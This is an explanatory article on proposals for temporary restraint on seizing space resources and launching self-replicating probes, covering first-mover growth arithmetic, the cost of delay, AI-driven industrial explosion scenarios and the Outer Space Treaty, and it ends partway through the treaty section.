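# Interim restraint on claiming space resources and launching self-replicating probes

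## What interim restraint in space means and who proposes it

Interim restraint in space is a proposed temporary rule against taking, or irreversibly using, large amounts of the matter and energy beyond Earth. No state, company or AI system could take a planet, the asteroid belt or another star until humanity had decided together how to use them. The idea comes from a book, a few essays and one long policy scenario, most of them published since the start of 2025 and nearly all by people who study the long-term effects of advanced AI.

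The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth, according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Collectors that caught one millionth of the Sun's output would therefore receive roughly a thousand times as much sunlight as Earth does. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion other stars, and there are billions of other galaxies.

Nobody can collect any of this today, and for most of the space age nobody expected to within a working lifetime. The writers calling for an immediate rule think AI could change that through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI and decades of progress take a few years. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a century of economic growth can fit into a decade, then a reader who thought humanity might develop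 space sometime this century should now think it might happen within two decades. That holds only if the explosion happens, which many people doubt.

These writers want a special rule because they worry about lock-in, not just speed. Lock-in is a situation that is very hard to change once reached. A company or country with a brief technical lead might seize so much of the solar system that it permanently outgrew every rival, without using force. Beyond the solar system, the main tool would be the self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. Because each copy can make more copies, a single launch could in principle spread probes through a galaxy, with nobody at home able to recall them.

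### From the long reflection to Plan A

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the reason for waiting in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He argues that humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level and keep it there. It should then undertake what he calls the long reflection, a long period of collective thought about which future is best, before it starts building that future. He reasons that a few centuries of thought would be short compared with the billions of years that might follow, and that a hasty choice could spoil all of them. Ord was writing about humanity's goals and proposed no rule for space, but a long reflection would lose most of its point if somebody launched the probes before it ended.

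In March 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposed that missions outside the solar system should require a high degree of international consensus. They listed the allocation of resources beyond Earth among the challenges that an intelligence explosion would bring. The rule would cover nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use, because they lie outside the solar system. But it leaves a very large gap, because it would still allow a first mover, meaning the actor that begins large-scale use of space resources before others can, to surround the Sun with collectors.

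MacAskill's August 2025 essay gives separate reasons for restraint inside and outside the solar system. Inside it, seizing resources could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority. Outside it, whoever receives the resources could shape the future for a very long time. He adds that agreements on restraint could also slow development, because an industrial boom run by AI would level off about a billion times lower without the Sun's full output.

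Forethought proposes several possible restraints, which vary in strictness. The strictest would ban owning or using certain types or quantities of space resources. A milder rule would let actors claim or use resources only with approval from many states. Weaker still are non-binding agreements between governments, which MacAskill would model on the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration. The weakest option is to rely on norms. Any of these could apply to the number of objects people send into orbit, to resources elsewhere in the solar system, or to extrasolar resources (matter and energy outside the solar system), but the limits on quantity have yet to be settled.

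The rules could be temporary, or they could be "if-then" rules that take effect only when some condition is met. MacAskill suggests two such conditions, that an intelligence explosion has begun or that the space economy has grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. World output is above $100 trillion a year, so the second would require a space economy of more than $1 trillion, and whether it had been met would depend heavily on whether satellite broadcasting and navigation count. The first condition has no numerical threshold, so somebody would have to declare that the explosion had started, quite possibly while the company or government involved denied it.

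MacAskill's most specific suggestion is a clause that lawmakers could add to any new space law or treaty. It would make travel beyond the solar system, or any claim to own extrasolar resources, conditional on international agreement. A variant would allow such travel, including by a craft like Voyager, only after verification that its purpose was science and not the acquisition of resources. MacAskill thinks someone could get this clause adopted "without much pushback", and that may be right, mainly because so few officials believe it would ever bind them. He says the relevant parties do not discuss large-scale space governance seriously because they think very rapid expansion is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. He also warns that his ideas have not been deeply vetted and that many may turn out to be misguided or worse. *Space governance*, published by the careers organisation 80,000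 Hours, found 400 to 500 people working directly on space governance and fewer than five researching it with the very long term in mind.

The longest proposal in the series, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026 and is mostly about AI. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI going wrong. The new scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

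In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, describes how the plan would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones. They move these into data centres that each side may audit. Companies keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at about the level of top human geniuses and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Around 2040, once humans are very sure of the results, they give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons and keep day-to-day policy for themselves. Superintelligence follows soon after. The superintelligences help plan humanity's future among the stars only after that point, in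 consultation with human governments.

Alexander argues against waiting longer because agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran, by his count, barely lasted two years. Inspectors would also miss 1.5% of chips, and a cheating government might use those to reach its own intelligence explosion in somewhat over a decade. These dangers shrink after the handover to trustworthy AI, and he says that if the AIs then want until 2100 to be certain, they should have it. Plan A therefore keeps the period when people could wreck the deal short and leaves the slow thinking for later. Ord also puts safety before reflection, but in Plan A AIs do much of the reflecting. It is uncertain whether they could do it well. In the Alignment Forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors agrees that making AIs good enough at philosophy "may be very difficult and not happen by default".

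The team kept space out of the main text and put it in an Epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement. Alexander reports that they feared talk of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. One idea in the supplement is that every probe sent to colonise another star might carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) builds on this and adds that launches might have to wait until people had reflected enough to settle the watchman's rules, and perhaps until technology had matured enough to show which dangers the watchman must guard against. The reason for the wait is that the scheme would be what the essay calls a lock-in event.

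Before 2040, Plan A restrains expansion into space mostly indirectly, because under its AI deal nobody in the 2030s has an AI that could take the planets apart. Alexander sums up the choice as nanobots eating the solar system in 2033 or cancer cures in 2035. His outline has no separate rule on space to fall back on, so if the AI deal broke down early, the restraint would end too. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Plan A team, says the plan isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the plan so implausible that he was not sure where to start.

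These proposals come from one small circle that takes the problem seriously, so their agreement is not independent support for the idea. Ord and MacAskill helped found the effective altruism movement together, three of the pieces come from Forethought, and the nightwatchman essay grew out of Plan A's supplement.

### Bans, shares and wilderness

A permanent ban on using space would settle the question that interim restraint keeps open. Such a ban would also be a form of lock-in, and in these writers' view possibly a terrible one. MacAskill says people do not yet have the wisdom to choose well about the use of space resources, so he wants new laws and institutions to lapse unless they are reauthorised.

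A scheme for dividing the resources differs from interim restraint because it sets out who gets what. Plan A's Epilogue contains such a scheme. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post that criticises it, describes a broad distribution of claims on space that holders may sell for assets on Earth, which would turn wealth from before the AI transition into permanent ownership of galaxies. The post compares these claims to the privatisation vouchers of post-Soviet Russia, which ordinary people sold cheaply and which left control in a few hands within a decade. According to the post, the supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell and a staged release of the resources. Such a waiting period would only delay trade in existing claims, whereas interim restraint would apply before anyone had a claim to sell.

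Interim restraint is easy to confuse with dividing up space because a division could be the decision that restraint buys time for. A division made too soon could also be the lock-in that restraint is supposed to prevent. *Carving up the future*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, recalls how Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world with no maps and the accounts of a single voyage, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. The post warns that whoever holds power as AI takes off may negotiate the terms for the long-term future just as fast, long before any probe launches. A rule that bans only launches and mining would not prevent this, so it would have to cover claims on paper as well.

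Some people would leave Mars or the Moon alone because they value those places for their own sake. They may well support a pause, but their reason would still apply after it ended. If humanity deliberated for two centuries and then chose to dismantle Mercury for solar collectors, a believer in planetary wilderness would still object, though interim restraint would give no grounds for objecting.

### One asteroid, and then all of them

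The proposals treat a company's request to mine a single asteroid quite differently from a request to use self-copying machines that could mine the whole asteroid belt. The Stimson Center notes that a 2015 US statute grants American businesses the right to extract resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate celestial bodies, but it is unclear how far that limits private mining.

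| Proposal | One ordinary mine | Self-copying miners across the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's long reflection | Would not stop it, since one asteroid forecloses very little | Conflicts with the idea, but supplies no rule to stop it |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's consensus rule | Would not stop it | Would not stop it unless a machine left the solar system |
| Ban above a set quantity | Would not stop it, unless the limit were very low | Would stop it |
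| Approval by many states | Stops it if they refuse | Stops it if they refuse |
| Non-binding agreement or norm | Could only discourage it | Could only discourage it |
| If-then ban | No effect before the trigger | Would stop it, if the trigger had come |
| Plan A's AI deal | Does not address it | Would probably stop it, since the deal confines AI-assisted growth to monitored zones |
| Nightwatchman on every probe | Would not stop it | Would not stop it unless a probe left for another star |

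Most of the proposals would allow ordinary mining, because they are meant to restrict only what is very large or irreversible. The approval rule is the only one that gives other states a veto over both requests, but it would require every small prospector to get approval from an international committee. A quantity limit burdens small firms less, but it must apply to the combined total that everyone takes. Otherwise, a thousand companies could claim one asteroid each and together take as much as the limit was meant to prevent.

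The first mine in space matters mainly for the precedent it sets. MacAskill suggests working now on norms for small uses of space that would still give good results at very large scale. A rule that whoever digs up a resource owns it may work for one asteroid, but once machines can copy themselves, it gives the solar system to whoever starts first.

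## How a first mover could take most of the solar system's resources

Almost all the energy in the solar system comes from the Sun, and almost all of it misses Earth. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, a little over two billion times the roughly 1.7 × 10^17 watts that Earth intercepts. Writers on space governance often round this ratio down to a billion.

People use about 2 × 10^13 watts today from all energy sources. If that figure doubled 13 times, it would match all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and after another 31 doublings it would match the Sun's whole output. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, doubling about every 30 years, people would need the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years, according to the physics blog Do the Math. At one doubling a year, reaching that level would take 44 years.

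Most of those doublings would have to happen away from Earth, because the energy people use ends up as heat. If people generated as much power on Earth as the Sun puts out, Earth's surface would be hotter than the Sun's, as Do the Math points out, and the heat would cause problems long before that. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) models how waste heat from exponentially growing energy use makes an Earth-like planet less habitable. By a rough calculation, if people used 600 times as much energy as now (about nine doublings), from sources other than sunlight, the planet would have to shed about 10% more heat and its surface would warm by roughly 7°C. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, but they can't collect more sunlight than Earth receives.

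### Industry that builds more industry

A company that builds a second factory today can't also build the workers to staff it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and argues that it could remove this limit by also running robots. These robots could build more robots, along with the mines, power plants and machine tools that robots need.

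To estimate how fast an economy run by robots could grow, Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The mathematician John von Neumann devised a way to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests its output in more capacity. Applied to the US tables, with robots in place of workers, his method gives a doubling time of about a year. Construction delays lengthen that, but it stays well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, and one that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years. Growth would also start slowly because there are so few robots now. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

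Many people doubt that anything like this will happen. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding notes that most economists expect growth rates to keep falling, and that many technologies cannot get orders of magnitude more efficient. The point about efficiency barely affects Binder's estimate, because he assumes no new inventions. His estimate depends much more on robots replacing nearly everyone in physical production, though he allows for this replacement being incomplete. If humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

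The estimate is much less certain for space, because Binder's tables describe mines and factories that have air, water, roads and a power grid. Nobody has yet smelted a tonne of metal on an asteroid.

Doubling times also have a lower limit, set partly by energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to build it. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* examines this limit. Payback time depends on how much material the equipment needs and how much energy it takes to make each kilogram, and no technology can reduce either to zero. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* raises much the same objection to claims about solar-powered factories that copy themselves very quickly. Space relaxes this limit somewhat, because a panel in a suitable orbit gets strong sunlight almost all the time, and at Mercury's distance from the Sun it would get nearly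 seven times as much as it does near Earth. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, discusses the case for doubling times as short as a week.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two actors expand into the same finite pool of resources. They grow at the same rate, and one of them is *k* doublings ahead. The leader then has 2^k times as much as the follower at every moment, including the moment when the pool runs out, so its final share is

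2^k / (2^k + 1)

A first mover that is one doubling ahead of its rival gets two thirds of the resources. A lead of two doublings gets it 80%, and a lead of five gets it 97%. A bigger pool of resources makes the race last longer but doesn't change these shares.

To get *k*, divide the length of the lead by the doubling time. The same one-year lead can therefore mean almost nothing or almost everything:

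| Doubling time | Doublings in a one-year lead | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years, roughly today's economy | 0.03 | 51% |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 53% |
| 1 year | 1 | 67% |
| 1 month | 12 | 99.98% |

Nobody knows which row applies to space. Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, cites a 2013 paper on building a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star. The paper assumed that each collector would take five years to build, and Stone treats this as essentially the doubling time. He calls five years extremely conservative and suspects days or weeks would be possible after AGI, though he says he still has to look into it.

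Growth like this also looks harmless until very late. The last doubling takes half the pool, and when the two actors have taken a thousandth of it, only ten doublings remain. MacAskill's suggested trigger for a ban, a space economy worth 1% of Earth's, would come far earlier. If energy use grew in step with economic value, about 50 doublings would remain at that point. Governments would have about 50 years to reach an agreement if each doubling took a year, or about four years if each took a month.

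The calculation leaves out a lot, including the possibility that the follower grows faster. Suppose the leader controls as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and needs 31 more doublings to reach the Sun's full output. A follower five doublings behind would catch up by then if its growth rate were 16% higher, which it might manage by copying the leader. But a leader that kept improving its machines could just as easily pull further ahead.

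There might also be more than two actors. With ten followers, each five doublings behind, the leader would end with 76% instead of 97%. Spacecraft also take months or years to travel between asteroids, so an industry that could double every week on one asteroid could not keep that up across the whole belt. The calculation also leaves out trade, treaties and attacks.

### Outgrowing everyone else

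In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all others combined, without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. He offers two arguments and says he holds his conclusions lightly.

The superexponential growth argument is about Earth. When two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. After AGI, however, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce still more output, and growth itself might speed up. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy:

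Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and *a* is a constant. The curve reaches infinity sooner for economies that start out larger. If one country starts out twice as large as another, the smaller one's output has only doubled by the time the larger one's curve reaches infinity. No real economy would reach infinite output, but the larger country could account for almost all of world output well before that point. Davidson says growth would have to speed up until output doubled every couple of years for this to happen.

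Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together as one bloc. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output before it could stop trading with the others without falling behind. Davidson thinks the US might pass half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar eightfold rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would bring the US share to about 70%. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

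No country makes everything it needs, so a leader without trade might have to rebuild the whole semiconductor supply chain at home. Davidson considers a case where losing trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still produce more than half of the world's output, and if economies were doubling every year or every week, its output would soon recover.

He takes copying much more seriously. Laggards can imitate what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. American AI firms would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the US. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build advanced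 robots, and the robots would then be in Germany.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to block sales abroad that its own companies wanted to make. He thinks a US-led bloc is most likely to try this, by extending today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it.

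How much copying helps depends on who has good AI. If only the leader has it, foreign engineers would take products apart at human speed, and most of what they learned would be out of date before they could use it. If rivals can rent or build AI of similar quality, they can speed up their copying too. Davidson says technological diffusion is the part of his argument he is least sure about, and the six months or so that one company might lead in AI could matter more than anything that happens in space.

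Davidson also thinks a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, though he considers it unlikely. If a company had $1 trillion of equipment that doubled every month, after nine months it would have $512 trillion, while everyone else would have about $400 trillion. He would bet against equipment doubling that fast right after AGI, but he later added that such fast doubling becomes more plausible once AI has finished rapidly improving its own software.

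### Grabbing what nobody owns

Davidson also argues that a country could take unclaimed resources, above all solar energy in space. It could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military power to seize more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources, and could then plausibly end up with everything beyond the solar system as well.

Davidson asks whether a winner-takes-all dynamic would give a country with 60% of world output more than 90% of the new resources. If it could take only 60%, the grab would not make it any more dominant than before. He finds such a dynamic plausible but doesn't try to settle the question.

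The head-start formula suggests that timing could produce such a dynamic. If all countries started at once, grew at the same rate and put in effort in proportion to their output, the country with 60% of output would finish with 60% of the resources. It would finish with 90% if the others started about 2.6 doublings later. With annual doublings, that delay is more than two and a half years, and rivals would probably notice and respond in that time. With monthly doublings, it is about 11 weeks, and rivals might not be able to respond that quickly.

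Even without a winner-takes-all dynamic, a grab for resources could make a temporary lead permanent, which is the danger MacAskill sees inside the solar system. Davidson imagines that the US reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, and other countries catch up. But if the US had divided up the solar system while it was still at 90%, it would keep 90% of the resources even after everyone had the same technology. This is the best reason for interim restraint in Davidson's essay, because the scenario requires only that the division happen while one country is temporarily far ahead, without any secrecy, attack or unusual first-mover advantage.

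### Earth first, then the Sun, then the stars

Stone divides the competition to control humanity's long-term future into three stages. In the first, an actor tries to dominate Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody succeeds, actors compete to capture the Sun's energy and build a Dyson swarm. If several actors remain after that, they compete for other star systems with interstellar probes. Stone thinks this last stage matters little, but admits that he may be in a minority.

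In an exchange with Stone, Davidson guessed that the solar stage might not add much, because Earth has so much room for growth that one actor would win there before anyone needed to go to space. Stone replied that he was open to this but didn't find it obvious. If Davidson is right, a rule about space would come too late to stop an actor from becoming dominant, but it could still stop them from making their dominance permanent if they obeyed it.

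A country that was losing on Earth might also try to win in space. Stone suggests a weaker actor could put its money into solar power off Earth while the leader kept building on the ground. He thinks this might work if the weaker actor already had mines and factories in space, if its rivals were too busy surviving to respond, if it spent an enormous amount, or if it built slowly and in secret. Secrecy seems the least likely of these, because nobody has the technology yet and developing it would take a very large programme. Stone doubts energy alone would be enough, and says he would be scared if he controlled a Dyson swarm run by AGI while somebody on Earth had a superintelligence.

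Companies could gain some of these advantages before AGI arrives. Stone lists access to asteroids, propellant depots, the lunar poles and launch capacity. Whoever holds these when AI suddenly makes space industry cheap would start several doublings ahead, even if they acquired them for ordinary reasons.

Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Davidson discuss several further first-mover advantages in a November 2026 podcast from Forethought (2026). These include experience with space robotics and the scarcity of good orbital slots. Slots are scarce near Earth, but orbits around the Sun have far more room, so a shortage of slots alone would not shut latecomers out of the solar system. An early start also brings more chances to iterate. If each generation of machines takes a month, an actor one year ahead has tested and corrected its design twelve more times than its rival. The leader's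 growth rate should then also be higher, so the 2^k formula would understate its final share. A latecomer could close some of this gap by watching which designs worked.

The last advantage on their list, and possibly the largest, is material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Orbital data centres depend on launch costs falling to about $100 a kilogram, according to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*. Even at that price, launching a million tonnes would cost $100 billion. A leader with working mines in space would pay to launch only its first few loads, while a follower would start by paying full price. The follower may well have to pay a launch company in the leader's own country, because the US already leads the world in launches and mass to orbit, according to CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*.

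Building in space is hard for everybody, because machines there can shed heat only by radiating it and nobody is there to repair them. Parrack and Davidson think cooling may not be a major problem for data centres in orbit, and they discuss whether the lack of repairs would make such centres unviable. Difficulties like these shrink the advantage of starting early. If they stretch the doubling time from one month to one year for both actors, a one-year lead falls from twelve doublings to one, and the leader's share falls from nearly everything to two thirds.

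Even if space favours defenders, as some people expect, this would mainly help whoever already holds resources. A latecomer could keep the few asteroids it had reached, but it would have no way to take back the other 97%. Defence does seem easier between stars, because an attacker light years away can only aim at what was there years ago, and the defender has the energy of a whole star close at hand. Inside the solar system, distances are much shorter, and a rocket climbing away from Earth is an easy target. An actor could also shade everyone else's collectors without using weapons by placing its own closer to the Sun, up to the point where the heat would ruin them.

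## What waiting would cost

A rule that held back the first mover would also hold back everyone else, and some of the universe would move permanently out of reach while they waited. Supporters of restraint reply that this loss is tiny compared with what slightly better decisions could gain. They are probably right about the lost galaxies, but what happens on Earth during the wait may be a bigger loss.

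### Galaxies that move out of reach

Gravity binds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies into the Local Group. The space between this group and everything else is expanding. In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion keeps speeding up because of dark energy, an unexplained energy that fills space. A spacecraft headed for a galaxy outside the group therefore has to cross a gap that grows as it travels, and beyond a certain distance the gap grows too fast for even light to cross.

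Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years today. The sphere inside it holds about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those we can currently observe. Relative to the galaxies, its edge moves inwards by about one light year a year. The radius therefore shrinks each year by one part in 16.5 billion and the volume by three times that fraction, roughly one part in 5 billion, so about three galaxies leave the sphere every year.

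| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still in reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the Local Group |

The percentages are much the same for any spacecraft faster than about 2% of the speed of light. Speed matters far more to the total reachable volume, because a craft limited to 10% of light speed could reach only a thousandth of what light can. By a rough calculation, raising the top speed from 50% to 51% of light speed would add 6% to the volume, enough to make up for about 300 million years of delay.

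In *The Precipice*, Ord rejects "a grand strategy of haste", even though waiting would lose whole galaxies every year, because he thinks the relative loss is what matters. A year's delay would be worth it if it improved humanity's chance of success, or the quality of what people did in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion.

Stars also burn fuel during the wait. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a year of uncollected sunlight is again about one part in five billion of what remains. Ord thinks lost starlight would matter even less if people learned to get energy from matter in other ways, such as dropping it into black holes, but nobody knows how to do that.

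The table assumes that dark energy stays constant, which has looked less certain since 2025. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to trace how space has expanded. In *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025), the DESI team combined its map with other measurements and found that the data favored changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which supernovae they included. Physicists usually want five sigma before claiming a discovery, and *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) still treats separating new physics from systematic errors as an open problem.

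If dark energy weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies people could reach, and they would lose less by waiting. The universe might also end. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, examine a model in which it may eventually collapse. A collapse would set a deadline, but if it were ten billion years away, a year's delay would use up only a ten-billionth of the time left.

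### Lives lost every second

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the loss from delay in lives, which makes it sound much worse. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, contains about 10^13 stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10^17 a second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 simulated people at a time. Each century of delay would lose about 10^38 possible lives, or 10^29 every second. If only biological people count, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

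Bostrom nevertheless tells utilitarians to put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically affect would last years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His enormous numbers are consistent with Ord's tiny ones, because a billion years contains ten million centuries, so a century's delay loses a ten-millionth of the total.

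Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimates that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's value. That is five times Ord's rate, but a century of waiting would still lose only a ten-millionth. If deliberation raised the value of the future by 1%, it would make up for about ten million years of waiting, or 50 million at Ord's rate.

### Dying while waiting

These sums assume that humanity is still there when the wait ends. Suppose waiting adds a 0.01% chance of extinction each year. Over a century that comes to about 1%, which is 100,000 times the cost of the lost galaxies. For small numbers, a wait of *T* years is worthwhile if

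g > T × (c + r)

Here *g* is the expected proportional gain from deliberation, *c* is the yearly cost of delay and *r* is the yearly extinction risk that waiting adds. With *c* at one billionth, the results are roughly:

| Extinction risk added per year | Cost of waiting a century | Longest wait that a 1% gain would repay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001% | 10 million years |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 10,000 years |
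| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 1% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10 years |

Nobody knows which row is right, and *r* is easy to overstate. It should include only the risk that expanding sooner would have removed. If a catastrophe would kill everyone whether or not humanity had settled other planets, its probability should not count toward *r*. Early expansion could also create new dangers, such as a war over the asteroid belt, which might make *r* negative. A restraint that calmed a race between great powers could be worthwhile even before any deliberation took place.

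Discounting future benefits affects the calculation in the same way as extinction risk. At a discount rate of 1% a year, waiting a century loses 63% of a benefit's value. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods, but governments routinely discount when they compare costs and benefits, so a finance ministry would not accept the billionth-a-year figure without a long argument.

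### People alive now

The case for patience is also weaker for anyone who cares mainly about people who already exist. About 60 million people die each year, and after a century's wait nearly everyone alive today would be dead. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view should weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before advanced technology arrives. He gives at least a 1% chance that some people alive today will survive to benefit from space settlement. If they could then live for billions of subjective years, even that small chance might be worth a great deal to them.

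But for these people only the medicine is urgent, and a rule about space need not slow medical research. Once they had the medicine, they could wait for the stars too, since a century is very little out of a billion years. A deal that slowed AI itself, as Plan A would, might well delay cures, but the delay would come from slowing AI and would happen even if the deal left space alone.

Restraint inside the solar system could affect living people sooner. If people's use of energy from sources other than sunlight doubled every year, the waste heat would warm Earth by roughly 7°C in just over nine years. People would be very rich by then, but they would have a reason to move industry off the planet. A limit on the quantity of resources claimed could allow for this, because even one millionth of the Sun's output is about 20 million times the energy people use today. Who received that allowance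 would matter a great deal, because a single actor that took all of it could outgrow everyone else.

### A refuge from catastrophe

Many people want settlements on other planets as insurance, so that a disaster on Earth could not end humanity. In the sum above, the value of this refuge is the part of *r* that settlement would remove. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, warns of a "very real risk" that sceptical arguments will delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Gottlieb, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, argues that some considerations are strong enough to permit colonising Mars even if people have a duty to conserve it for science.

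A refuge would help most against disasters that stay on one planet, such as an asteroid impact. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, quotes Ord as doubting that it would be enough, because war, disease and tyranny on one planet make the same problems somewhat more likely on others, and a hostile AI would probably reach all of them. The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects settlement to create new dangers, and compares a settled solar system to the Polynesian islands with hydrogen bombs.

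The post responds that some settlers would deliberately cut themselves off and refuse all messages, possibly with a superintelligence of their own to keep intruders out. If there were enough settlements, only a few would have to survive. A commenter finds this unconvincing, because an AI that could wipe out people on Earth could probably also reach Pluto, where people would be much easier to kill. The commenter seems right about the next century or so, when any settlement would probably depend on supplies from Earth. Advanced AI is the danger that most worries the people proposing restraint, and it is one of the dangers a refuge would help least against.

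Restraint could still leave most of this insurance in place. A self-sufficient town on Mars might need tens of thousands of people and a few mines, but it would not need the asteroid belt or a noticeable share of the Sun's light. A rule aimed at large or irreversible uses could allow such settlements, along with scientific missions. A colony at another star is harder to exempt, because it would be both the best refuge and the first claim on a new star. Blocking it would be a real loss, although the voyage would probably take decades or centuries, so the colony could not protect anyone soon.

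### If deliberation settles nothing

Waiting is worthwhile only if people choose better afterwards. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes MacAskill as hoping that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. They may never converge, so the calculation has to use the expected gain. A 10% chance of making the future 10% better counts as a gain of 1%, and so does a 1% chance of doubling its value.

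The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* illustrates how much could be at stake. A universe full of barely happy minds could be the best outcome on one leading theory of population ethics, but would be a disaster on another, which counts only welfare above some threshold as good. If people settled the universe based on the wrong theory, they could lose most of its potential value. According to the post, AI will probably do more useful thinking in a few years than humans could in 1,000. If that is right, the wait could be short enough for the risk of extinction during it to matter much less.

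Deliberation might also make the choice worse. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises the concern that limits on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* says that leaving the decision to wiser people keeps options open, but that most of the expected harm plausibly comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than we could now. If such agents took power on Earth during the wait, they would make the decision.

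The length of the wait then becomes critical. The economist Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects suggestions ranging from centuries to millions of years. At an added risk of 0.01% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years and practically no chance of surviving a million. Hanson also fears that people would grow used to a static world. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the pause might last forever. A rule that lapsed unless states renewed it would prevent that, though agreements tend to weaken over time anyway.

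A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* would rather have people reflect while they expand, because long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against experience. This is a good argument for small settlements, where people could try out different ways of living and abandon the ones that failed. It is much weaker for self-replicating probes, because nobody could call them back if the experiment went badly.

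## What space law forbids and what it leaves open

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids any nation to take any part of space for itself, so a rule of interim restraint would build on existing law. The treaty has more than 110 parties, including the US, Russia and China. But states still disagree about what counts as taking, so it is unclear whether the ban would stop a first mover.

### The Outer Space Treaty, clause by clause

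Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes space "free for exploration and use by all States" and gives them free access to all areas of celestial bodies. It also requires states to use space for the benefit of all countries, whatever their wealth or scientific level. Governments have never agreed how much benefit that means or how a company would deliver it, so in practice this requirement is an aspiration.

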